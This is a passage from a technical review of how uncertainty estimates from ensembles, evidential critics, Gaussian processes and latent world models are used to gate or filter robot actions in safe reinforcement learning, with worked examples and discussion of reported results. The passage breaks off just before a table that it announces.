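One way to detect a guess is to train an ensemble of critics and measure how much they disagree. Suppose five critics give one action risks of 2%, 3%, 2%, 4% and 3%, and another action risks of 1%, 40%, 5%, 22% and 12%. The averages are 2.8% and 16%, so both actions pass a risk test with a 20% threshold. The standard deviations are 0.7 and 14 percentage points, so an uncertainty test can reject the second action.

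The critics can also agree without evidence. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) point out in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an ensemble trained on data without any rewards may learn to predict zero everywhere. A safety ensemble trained on data without any violations could likewise predict zero risk with no disagreement. The paper's remedy is to add a different fixed random function to each network's output. Training cancels out this function where there are data, and the networks continue to differ elsewhere.

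Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. It repeatedly switches off a random selection of the network's units and computes the risk, then uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty. Osband and colleagues prove that with a fixed dropout rate, this spread stays the same when the whole data set is duplicated. In the earlier example of lifting glasses, the record of the rim grip (1,000 breakages in 50,000 lifts) is the record of the side grip (1 in 50) repeated a thousand times. Dropout would therefore give both grips the same uncertainty, although the rim grip has a thousand times as much evidence.

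Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp's collision-avoidance simulation shows a similar weakness in practice. They combined five networks with 20 dropout passes each and then changed the obstacle's behaviour. The average variance of the collision predictions stayed at 0.001, even when they added noise to the observations, and rose to 0.007 only when they removed some observations. The variance of their Bayesian network, which learns a mean and a variance for every weight, went from 0.002 in training to 0.003 with the new behaviour, 0.006 with added noise and 0.039 with missing observations. Rounding could account for much of the first increase, but the other two are clear.

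Evidential regression also uses one network, and it needs only one pass. Instead of a single risk, the critic returns four numbers, $(m, \nu, \alpha, \beta)$, that describe a belief about the risk. Shithil and Liu apply it to the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\big(y/(1-y)\big)$, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The first output, $m$, is the best estimate on this scale. The second, $\nu$, acts like the number of observations that support $m$. The last two describe the noise in the targets, whose expected variance is $\beta/(\alpha-1)$. The epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the belief about the mean:

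$$\sigma_{\text{epi}}^2 = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)} .$$

Take $m = -3$, which corresponds to a risk of 4.7%, with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2$. The expected noise variance is then 1, and the epistemic variance is $1/\nu$.

| Evidence $\nu$ | Epistemic variance | Risk within two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.7% to 26.9% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.8% to 11.9% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3.9% to 5.7% |

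The best estimate is 4.7% in every row, but averaging the risk over the whole belief in the first row gives about 7%, because the range extends further above that estimate than below it. A risk test based only on $m$ is therefore slightly too optimistic about actions with little evidence.

### SEVI on simulated and real robots

SEVI, the method of Shithil and Liu, uses this variance as the uncertainty $u$ in its two-threshold gate. For the USB task, the thresholds are 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for epistemic variance, chosen with the help of 50 successful and 50 failed runs. In the table above, the uncertainty test would reject the action with $\nu = 1$ and accept the other two. The risk threshold looks high, and discounting makes it effectively higher. With SEVI's $\gamma$ of 0.99, a certain violation reaches an estimated risk of 0.65 only when it is within 42 steps, or about four seconds on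 the real robot. For extra caution, SEVI trains two critics and uses the higher of their risks and the higher of their variances.

The recovery policy learns entirely offline, because trial and error near failure could damage the robot. Human operators steered the robot from near-failures back to safer positions, 150 times for each simulated task and 200 times for the real one. The policy learns to lower the estimated risk while staying close to these demonstrations. Its reward does not include uncertainty, so only its training to stay close to the demonstrations discourages it from entering states where the critic's low risk estimate is a guess.

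Each of SEVI's three test tasks has its own constraints. In the simulated block task, the robot must not drop a block or leave the top one unsupported. In the simulated nut task, it must not drop the nut, jam it or move it out of reach. The real arm that plugs in the USB connector must not enter keep-out regions on a motherboard or use excessive force. To create out-of-distribution conditions, Shithil and Liu moved the cameras and objects in simulation. For the real robot, they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables around it.

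They first used balanced accuracy to measure how well each critic distinguished unsafe runs from safe ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe runs that the critic flags and the share of safe runs that it does not flag. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Task and conditions | Ordinary critic | Dropout | Ensemble of five | Evidential, risk only | Evidential, risk and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
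| Block, familiar | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Block, shifted | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Nut, familiar | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Nut, shifted | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| USB, familiar | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| USB, shifted | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

The evidential critic comes first in every row when its uncertainty output is used, but is no better than an ordinary critic without it. Even with that output, it misses many failures. It flagged 57% of unsafe runs and 9% of safe ones on the shifted USB task, and only 48% of unsafe runs on the shifted nut task.

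Adding the uncertainty test raised the share of safe runs that triggered no alarm in all six settings, for example from 64% to 91% on the shifted USB task. But a second trigger for the alarm can't by itself reduce false alarms. The two versions must also have differed in something else, such as the risk threshold, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty test.

On the USB task, Shithil and Liu also measured calibration error, the average gap between a method's confidence and how often it is right. The error was 0.07 for SEVI, 0.29 for dropout and 0.38 for the ensemble in familiar conditions, and 0.09, 0.13 and 0.30 in shifted conditions. The ensemble was much closer to SEVI at ranking cases from certain to uncertain. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 to SEVI's 0.92 in familiar conditions and 0.89 to 0.94 in shifted ones. A threshold depends mainly on the ranking,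 so recalibrating the ensemble might remove much of its disadvantage.

Speed is the other argument for evidential regression. On the robot, one assessment took 2.6 milliseconds with SEVI, 2.4 with the ordinary critic, 4.2 with dropout and 8.2 with the ensemble. But the robot chooses an action only every 100 milliseconds, so the ensemble would have been fast enough. The difference in speed matters more for faster control loops or larger networks.

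The most important measure is how often robots broke constraints while learning. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run and the final success rate on the USB task. Each training run on the real robot lasted three hours.

| Method | Block | Nut | USB | USB success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 270 | 450 | 56 | 71% |
| Ordinary critic, risk test | 220 | 358 | 35 | 68% |
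| Evidential critic, risk test | 234 | 360 | 32 | 66% |
| Evidential critic, both tests | 154 | 310 | 15 | 83% |

The last three rows use the same recovery policy. The uncertainty test made a large difference to the results, and changing the type of critic made little. The combined gate also did better in separate USB trials of two kinds of recovery: backing away from an unintended contact (16 unsafe events instead of 32) and freeing a stuck connector (15 instead of 33).

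Even the best result amounts to one unsafe event every 12 minutes. Shithil and Liu acknowledge that SEVI can't rule out violations, since both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data. They add that the recovery movements are not optimised for efficiency, and that early in training the robot may switch back and forth near the point of failure.

### What the evidential variance measures

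The formula for the epistemic variance would be correct if $\nu$ really counted observations, but training doesn't ensure that it does. The main part of the training loss measures how well the predicted distribution fits the targets. This distribution depends on $m$, on $\alpha$ and on its squared width, $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$. As Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, explain, different pairs of $\nu$ and $\beta$ give the same width. With $\alpha = 3$, for example:

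| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Squared width | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3.20 | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 1.33 | 0.02 |

All three rows fit any data set equally well, but SEVI's USB threshold would reject the action in the first row and accept it in the other two.

The choice depends on a second part of the loss, $|z-m|(2\nu+\alpha)$, where $z$ is the target on the log-odds scale. This term lowers $\nu$ wherever the prediction error is large. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 noisy points from a cubic curve and found that the errors in the first rounds of training largely determined the final $\nu$. The supposed epistemic uncertainty thus reflects how quickly the network learned each region. It was high outside the range of the data, as it should be, but they conclude that only relative differences are meaningful.

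Noise also produces large errors, so the estimate can include aleatoric uncertainty. A gate might then raise false alarms for an action like the rim grip, whose outcomes vary but whose breakage rate is well known. Meinert and colleagues reduce this effect by dividing the error by the predicted width. SEVI uses the original version, without this division.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose comparing an evidential network's epistemic uncertainty with the spread of predictions from many ordinary networks, each trained on a newly drawn data set of the same size. In a simulation with 100 such data sets, the evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from this spread, especially where there were no data. The size of the evidential uncertainty depended on how strongly the engineer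 weighted the second part of the loss, which works like a fixed budget of uncertainty for the training data. Jürgens and colleagues accept that ranking inputs by this uncertainty can still be useful, which would explain why evidential networks are good at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) show in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that, for classification, many evidential methods train towards a spread that doesn't depend on the number of examples, so the learned uncertainty would not vanish even with infinite data. They regard these methods as detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, and suggest training the evidential network to imitate an ensemble built by resampling the data, which takes more computation. SEVI's critic performs regression, so this result doesn't automatically apply to it, but Meinert and colleagues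 criticise the exact loss that the critic uses.

Shithil and Liu tested whether their uncertainty estimate responds to the amount of training data. They collected 200 runs in which the robot got stuck in a narrow gap between two ports, and trained critics on 20, 100 or all 200 of them, three times each. On 50 further runs from the same gap, the uncertainty fell consistently as the training data increased. This supports interpreting the estimate as a relative measure that is higher in less familiar situations.

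The test doesn't show that the variance has the right size. It also can't separate the amount of evidence from ease of learning, since more data from the gap would also reduce the prediction errors that drive $\nu$ down. Every run came from one place and ended in failure, so the test provides little evidence about other unfamiliar situations. A variance of the wrong size is tolerable for a gate as long as engineers set the threshold on the same scale that the critic uses in operation. Retraining the critic may shift that scale, and the old threshold may no longer fit.

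### Uncertainty several steps ahead

Bootstrapping creates another problem, however one measures uncertainty. Suppose a robot enters a corridor that ends at a door it has never opened. Opening the door either never causes a violation or causes one 40% of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely. At the door, a good critic estimates a risk of 20% with high uncertainty. One step earlier, the target is always 20% times the discount, which the critic can learn exactly, so its uncertainty is low. The warning comes only at the door, when it may be too late to turn round.

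Osband and colleagues prove a simple version of this. When a normally distributed estimate is fitted to an independent, uncertain target by minimising squared error, the best fit has the correct mean and zero variance. SEVI uses a different loss but has a similar problem, because its target includes the next step's estimated risk but not the variance of that estimate. Its uncertainty test measures how well the critic can predict the target, which may itself be wrong.

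O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, pass uncertainty back in the same way that a critic passes back value. If $w(s,a)$ is the uncertainty that arises at the current step, the long-run uncertainty $U$ satisfies

$$U(s,a) = w(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a' \mid s')\,U(s',a') ,$$

where $\bar P$ is the average transition probability under the learner's current beliefs. In the corridor, $w$ is zero until the door, so the door's full uncertainty reaches the entrance. The equation adds variances, which matters over long stretches. If ten independent steps each contribute a variance of 0.01, the total is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.32. Adding the ten standard deviations would give 1.0, about three times too much.

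O'Donoghue and colleagues developed the equation for rewards and used it to steer agents towards uncertain states. A safety gate could replace rewards with violations and steer agents away from those states. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that $U$ is at least as large as the true variance when rewards are bounded and no state recurs within an episode, so a gate based on it would tend to raise false alarms. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) derives an equation that gives the variance itself, by subtracting the average effect of chance from the uncertainty at each step. *Some Supervision Required* (2022) also adds up one-step uncertainties over future steps, but notes that learning the sum from single observed transitions inflates it.

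An ensemble can pass uncertainty from later states back to earlier ones without an extra equation, provided that each critic learns from its own estimates for the later states. If one critic estimates no danger behind the door and another estimates 40%, the first predicts no danger at the entrance and the second predicts nearly 40%, so their predictions still differ. If all the critics learn from one shared target, this difference disappears.

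Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that shared targets can reverse the intended caution. Many reward-learning methods train the whole ensemble on one deliberately pessimistic target, such as the mean minus the standard deviation. Over many updates, the way the network generalises between states can turn this deduction into a bonus. This made the estimates too optimistic in 221 of 1,000 simulated examples. Under their assumptions, this can't happen with independent targets. SEVI also uses a shared cautious target, computed from the higher of its two critics' risk estimates. The analysis covers a different rule, so it is a reason to check SEVI's targets but doesn't prove that they fail.

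### Penalising uncertain risk during training

A gate blocks individual actions and leaves the task policy's objective alone. One can instead raise the estimated risk of unfamiliar actions during training, so that the task policy learns to avoid them. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, do this by adding a term to the critic's loss:

$$\kappa\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)]\big) .$$

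Minimising this term lowers the estimated risk of recorded actions and raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose. The weight $\kappa$ sets the strength of both effects, which cancel if the policy chooses the same actions as in the data. The policy then learns to maximise reward while keeping the inflated risk estimate below a limit. When the agent acts, it draws up to 100 actions from the policy and looks for one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the action with the lowest estimate, because there is no fallback policy.

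In five simulated settings, this reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on each new policy's probability of failure, which contains the term

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

Here $\delta$ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in risk from following the new policy for one step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, this term is 140. The critic's average overestimate, multiplied by 100, is subtracted from it. The overestimate would have to be about 1.4 to cancel the term, but two probabilities can differ by at most 1. At such values, the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

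Raising risk estimates too broadly makes safe and dangerous actions look alike, which gives little guidance for improving the policy. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the penalty to the uncertainty. Its Uncertain Safety Critic computes a score $u$ from how strongly a state and action could still change the critic's parameters, given the other examples in the batch. The penalty's weight is $\ln(1+u)$, doubled if the predicted cost is above average, so it is close to zero for familiar actions and largest for unfamiliar actions with high predicted cost.

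Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's map of costs with the true one on a navigation task with many hazards. The error in the direction and steepness of the slopes was 0.10 for the new critic, 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. The new critic's advantage in actual safety is less clear. The paper reports about 40% fewer violations, which matches a comparison with an agent that had no safety critic on a button-pressing task. On that task, the average cost was 6.01 with the new critic, 5.96 with an ordinary critic and 5.57 with the conservative one, although the new critic led to a higher reward than either. With the new critic, the average cost stayed within its limit on two of the six tasks and narrowly exceeded it on a third.

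The method also reduces uncertainty without new observations, by giving the most uncertain examples artificial costs interpolated from nearby examples for which the critic's uncertainty is low. This improved the average cost on all six tasks. But if a small hazard lies between several safe examples, interpolation would mark it as safe and remove the high uncertainty that served as a warning.

A penalty lets reward outweigh safety. It also obscures the reason for caution, because once the critic has raised its risk estimate, that number does not show whether an action is dangerous or merely unfamiliar. A gate keeps danger and unfamiliarity separate, but it needs a fallback policy that works from any state in which it takes over. In Shithil and Liu's experiments, an agent trained with a penalty on violations had 37 unsafe events per session on the USB task, about as many as the gates that used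 risk alone and more than twice as many as the combined gate. However, that penalty ignored uncertainty, and neither their study nor that of Bethell and colleagues compares a gate with a penalty when both account for uncertainty about risk.

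## Uncertainty in a learned model of the world

A safety critic learns the risk of an action from past violations, whereas a learned model of the world learns from every recorded step, safe or not. The gate checks the model's predicted states against the constraint. If engineers can write the constraint in terms of the state, for example as a maximum tilt angle, the model needs no violations in its training data. However, errors accumulate from one predicted step to the next, so the gate also needs an uncertainty estimate for each prediction.

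### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts a quantity from recorded examples and returns a mean and a variance at every point. It assumes that similar inputs lead to similar outputs, and it measures similarity with a kernel such as

$$k(x,x') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{|x-x'|^2}{2\ell^2}\Big) ,$$

where the length-scale $\ell$ sets how far an example remains informative and $\alpha^2$ is the variance far from any data. Let $y$ be the recorded outputs, $K$ the similarities among the recorded inputs, $k_*$ their similarities to a new input $x_*$, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The prediction at $x_*$ is then

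$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} y , \qquad \text{variance} = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_* .$$

With $\alpha = \ell = 1$, a noise variance of 0.01 and a single recorded example, the standard deviation is 0.10 at the example, 0.48 at a distance of half a length-scale, 0.80 at one length-scale and 1.00 at three, where the example no longer helps. A hundred recordings at the same point would lower the standard deviation there to 0.01, so repeated evidence reduces uncertainty in a Gaussian process, unlike in dropout.

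The variance depends only on the kernel and on where the data lie, not on the recorded outputs. The learner usually fits the kernel to the same data, and a poor fit can make the variance badly wrong. In this example, if the learner set $\ell$ to 3 instead of 1, the standard deviation at a distance of 1 would fall from 0.80 to 0.34.

### Shielding with a recovery check

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses these predictions to decide when a backup controller must take over. The backup controller is linear and pushes the system towards a balance point in proportion to its distance from that point. The method also needs an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves while the backup controller acts, whatever the disturbances. Every state in this region must satisfy the constraint, and every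 episode must begin inside the region.

An agent that stayed in the invariant set would be safe but might learn little, because the set is often much smaller than the set of safe states. The agent may therefore leave it as long as the backup controller could bring it back. Before each action, the shield makes the following check:

1. It describes the current state by a Gaussian distribution centred on the observation, with the variance of the sensor noise.
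2. It predicts one step with the task policy's action and then further steps with the backup controller, up to a fixed horizon. The exact distribution after each step has no simple formula, so the method replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance.
3. Around each predicted mean $\mu$, it draws an ellipsoid that extends $z$ standard deviations.
4. If all the ellipsoids lie in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant set, the task policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

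For a state variable $i$ with a lower limit $a_i$ and an upper limit $b_i$, the check is simply

$$a_i \le \mu_i - z\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}} \quad \text{and} \quad \mu_i + z\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}} \le b_i ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the predicted covariance. Suppose a pole may tilt by at most 12 degrees and the model predicts 8. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, $z$ is 3.72. A standard deviation of 0.7 degrees puts the edge of the ellipsoid at 10.6 degrees, so the action passes. A standard deviation of 1.2 degrees puts it at 12.5, and the backup controller takes over although the predicted angle is the same. The covariance combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so either can trigger the switch.

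The controller affects how fast the ellipsoids grow. If every step adds a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees and the dynamics enlarge existing deviations by 10%, the standard deviation after ten steps is 0.52 degrees. If the controller instead shrinks deviations by 10% per step, the standard deviation is 0.21 degrees. A better backup controller therefore lets the agent explore further.

### The safety bound and its conditions

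Let $\epsilon_t$ be the tolerated probability that recovery fails after the action at step $t$. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that

$$\Pr(\text{no violation up to step } T) \ge 1 - \sum_{t=0}^{T} \epsilon_t .$$

In the proof, the agent starts in the invariant set, where the backup controller can keep it safe. At each later step, either the new action passes the check, which confirms that recovery is still possible, or the backup controller continues the recovery that an earlier check approved. Adding up the tolerances gives the bound. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 98% over 200 steps and 90% over 1,000. The paper lists these two bounds for balancing a pole on a cart and for a hopping robot, but its results table gives the tolerance as 1 in 100,000, which would raise the 200-step bound to 99.8%.

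The bound holds only if the Gaussian process is calibrated, meaning that the true next state stays within a range set by the predicted variance. This is hardest to ensure early in training, when the agent has little data, and Goodall and Belardinelli saw temporary violations then. The proof also assumes that Gaussians are adequate substitutes for the exact distributions. They tested this with 5,000 sampled futures per task. The pole samples mostly passed, but those for one obstacle-avoidance task failed at 13 of 21 predicted steps. With so many samples, even a small departure from a Gaussian can cause a failure. Passing isn't strong evidence either, because a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 depends on events that would occur an average of only 0.5 times in 5,000 samples.

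Another gap is that $z$ comes from the normal distribution of a single variable. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid of 3.72 standard deviations misses 0.8% of the distribution instead of 0.01%. For a flat limit, such as a maximum angle, the chance of crossing it at any one predicted step is still at most 1 in 10,000. But these chances add up over several limits and many predicted steps, so the real tolerance per action is looser than the stated one.

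In experiments on ten simulated tasks with five runs each, the shielded agent had no violations at the end of training. The table compares it with DMPS, a shield that uses the exact dynamics and ran without disturbances, and with CPO, which limits only the expected cost and has no backup controller. Each cell gives the average reward and the share of safe episodes.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | DMPS | CPO |
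|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cart while balancing a pole | 30.7, 100% | 65.1, 100% | 152.0, 98.0% |
| Driving up a hill without hitting a wall | 91.3, 100% | 81.2, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% |
| Reaching a target past an obstacle | 22.9, 100% | 20.2, 100% | 15.3, 93.9% |
| Hopping robot | 1,000, 100% | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 97.6% |

Among the methods without violations, the new shield had the highest reward in seven of the ten tasks, including two ties, though several of its leads are smaller than the standard errors. Avoiding violations can reduce reward. In the moving cart task, CPO earned about five times as much reward as the shield, with violations in 2% of episodes.

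On the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The backup controller kept the robot balanced, and the reward of 1,000 is the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the backup controller and the size of the invariant set. Computing this set also requires some knowledge of the dynamics, which the method otherwise treats as unknown. For the hopping robot, they derived the controller from a linear approximation of the simulator's own dynamics.

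The analytic check is much faster than sampling but still slow. Looking 20 steps ahead on the cart and pole took 1.7 seconds with 1,000 recorded examples. Checking 5,000 sampled futures took 36 seconds, and a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence would require about 46,000 samples. The computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of examples, so the method uses approximations for large data sets. The authors expect difficulties with more than about 20 state variables.

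### Predictive safety filters

A shield of this kind either accepts the task policy's action or replaces it with the action of one fixed controller. A predictive safety filter can also alter the action slightly. At every step, it searches for sequences of actions $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that keep all predicted states within the constraint and lead to a terminal set, where the system can remain safe indefinitely. Among these, it chooses one whose first action is as close as possible to the task policy's action $a$, so it leaves $a$ unchanged if a safe plan can begin with it. The system executes $u_0$, and the filter plans again from the observed result.

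Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five small neural networks, which can learn from much larger data sets. Their filter, UPSi, solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} |a-u_0|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal R_n \subseteq \mathbb S , \quad \mathcal R_n \times \{u_n\} \subseteq \mathbb C , \quad \mathcal R_N \subseteq \mathbb T .$$

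$\mathcal R_n$ contains all the states that could occur by chance after $n$ steps, $\mathbb S$ is the set of states that satisfy the constraint, and $\mathbb T$ is the terminal set. The new set, $\mathbb C$, contains the states and actions for which the ensemble is sufficiently certain. Without it, the search tends to find plans that look safe only because the model is wrong about them, a problem known as model exploitation.

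To define $\mathbb C$, the method separates noise from disagreement. Each network $e$ predicts a mean $\mu_e$ and a noise variance $\sigma_e^2$. For a single state variable, UPSi combines the predictions of the $E$ networks as follows:

$$\bar\sigma^2 = \Big(\frac1E\sum_e \frac{1}{\sigma_e^2}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\sigma^2\,\frac1E\sum_e\frac{\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac1E\sum_e(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2 .$$

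The noise variance $\bar\sigma^2$ is the aleatoric part and the disagreement $\hat\sigma^2$ is the epistemic part. A state and action belong to $\mathbb C$ if

$$\frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2+\hat\sigma^2} \ge \xi ,$$

averaged over the state variables. With $\xi = 0.9$, the epistemic variance may be at most a ninth of the noise variance. If the networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 1 cm, they pass where the noise has a standard deviation of at least 3 cm and fail where it is smaller. The test is therefore strict where the world is nearly deterministic and lenient where it is noisy, however close the constraint is.

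The Gaussian-process shield widens its ellipsoids for both noise and epistemic uncertainty. UPSi widens its predicted sets only for noise and forbids plans through regions where the epistemic uncertainty is too high. This keeps the sets small, but it relies on the model having negligible bias inside $\mathbb C$. Under this and other assumptions, Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the sets contain every state the system could reach. In a test with a highly accurate model of the cart and pole, the sets contained the simulated states from 100,000 runs.

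The full filter used for training was simplified in ways that the authors acknowledge break its formal guarantees. It left out the correction for errors in the linear approximation and required only the central predicted path to stay in $\mathbb C$. If it found no other plan, it could break a constraint at a heavy penalty. When the search failed, the filter continued with the last valid plan. Once that plan ran out, it executed the task policy's action unfiltered, because the initial controller might not work everywhere in the enlarged terminal set.

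The comparison with XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter without a certainty constraint, covered three simulated tasks, with eight runs per method on each task. The ranges in the table span the lowest to the highest result of the eight runs.

| Task | Steps without a valid plan, UPSi | Same, XMPSC | Actions altered after training, UPSi | Same, XMPSC | Time per search, UPSi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
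| Pendulum | 0.04% | 0.56% | 11–52% | 0–50% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Cart and pole | 0.75% | 7.15% | 46–96% | 0–80% | 0.27–1.7 s |
| Drone | 0.42% | 0.65% | 81–100% | 0–39% | 10–26 s |

UPSi had fewer violations during training, especially with the cart and the drone, and earned about as much reward as unfiltered learning. It altered most of the drone's actions, but the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies its constraints, so frequent changes don't necessarily mean that the drone lost control of its task. The two filters construct their predicted sets differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the certainty constraint. The drone version takes 10 seconds or more per decision, which is still too slow for a real drone.

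### From measured states to camera images

The drone's state has 12 numbers. A robot with two colour cameras of 128 by 128 pixels receives about 98,000 numbers at every step, and nobody can write "the top block is about to fall" as a limit on pixel values. A latent world model compresses the images into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state $z$, and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier trained on labelled failures then estimates from $z$ whether the constraint has been broken.

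A world model can discard evidence of danger when it compresses observations. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state, and a filter must then treat both alike. For example, if the encoder ignores hairline cracks, the filter cannot distinguish a cracked glass from an intact one. Disagreement within an ensemble may give no warning, because both glasses resemble the training data. The paper compares three places to use the safety labels: in a classifier on top of an already trained world model, in the training of the world model itself, or in a separate encoder beside it.

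Latent safety filters use the world model to compute a safety value function. The method comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can still avoid failure. Let $\ell(z)$ be a safety margin that is negative in a failure state and positive otherwise, and let $z'$ be the next latent state after action $a$. The value function satisfies

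$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\big\} .$$

$V(z)$ is the lowest margin along the best available route. If the margins on that route are 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.8, the value at the start is 0.1. A negative value means no sequence of actions avoids failure. $V(z)$ is defined for the best possible fallback policy acting from $z$ onward, unlike a safety critic that estimates how likely a violation is under a given policy.

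The robot learns $V$ and a fallback policy entirely from futures generated by the world model. The fallback policy picks the action with the highest value. During operation, the filter predicts the state that would follow the task policy's action and switches to the fallback policy if that state's value is at or below a small threshold. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, a 2025 paper on smoother latent filters, uses such a value function in an optimisation that adjusts the task policy's action instead of switching abruptly to the fallback policy.

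This method is only as reliable as the futures the world model imagines. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a Dubins car, a simple vehicle model with constant speed and limited steering. Their training data contained no images of the car entering one of two forbidden zones. When the world model imagined the car driving into that zone, the car jumped to a safe place in the next imagined image. A value function trained on such futures would rate driving into the zone as safe.

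### Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

UNISafe, the method of Seo and colleagues, counts transitions that the world model can't predict reliably as failures. It trains an ensemble of small networks to predict the next latent state, each returning a Gaussian distribution $f_k$. Because the world model tends to turn unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking latent states, the predicted state alone reveals little. UNISafe instead measures uncertainty about the transition, from a latent state and an action, using the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

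$$u = H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K f_k\Big) - \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K H(f_k), \qquad H(f) = -\ln\int f(z)^2\,dz .$$

The entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. The first term is the spread of all the predictions pooled together, and the second is the average spread within each prediction, which represents noise. What remains is disagreement. For two networks that predict a single number with the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ and means a distance $\Delta$ apart, the formula reduces to

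$$u = -\ln\frac{1+e^{-\Delta^2/(4\sigma^2)}}{2} .$$

If the means are 1 cm apart, $u$ is 0.38 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm and 0.03 when the standard deviation is 2 cm. The variance of the two means is the same in both cases, so a gate based on that variance would respond identically. Like UPSi's ratio, $u$ measures disagreement relative to noise. Its maximum is $\ln K$, about 1.6 for five networks, which it reaches once the predictions no longer overlap.

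UNISafe then replaces the safety margin with

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\} ,$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive scale factor and conformal prediction sets the threshold $\epsilon$ from held-out data. The new margin is negative in a known failure state and also wherever $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$. The value function and the fallback policy are otherwise computed as before, so the fallback policy learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations in advance.

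This addresses the late warning in the corridor that ends at an unopened door. With the new margin, opening the door counts as a failure if it is unfamiliar enough, and $V$ propagates that failure back to the last point where the robot can still turn round. Unlike the uncertainty Bellman equation, $V$ doesn't add up uncertainties across steps, so ten steps just below the threshold count as safe even though their errors may accumulate. Seo and colleagues also note that the value function ignores aleatoric uncertainty and so optimises for the expected safety violation, not the worst case.

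### The Dubins car

Because the Dubins car has simple known dynamics, Seo and colleagues could compare the learned value functions with the exact answer. In one experiment, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle, and the data consisted of 1,000 expert runs that kept clear of danger and 50 random runs. A filter that accounted only for the labelled failures classified 30% of unsafe states as safe. UNISafe reduced this to 5%.

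The effect on driving was smaller. In 181 difficult starts, with the car pointing towards the obstacle, the share of safe runs rose from 63% to 82%. Over all of the roughly 10,000 starts from which the car could avoid the obstacle, the share fell from 98% to 97%. Most of these starts were easy, and UNISafe's extra caution did not improve the overall result.

The benefit also depended on how fully the data covered dangerous situations. The table shows the balanced accuracy of the two value functions as random runs were added to the 1,000 expert runs.

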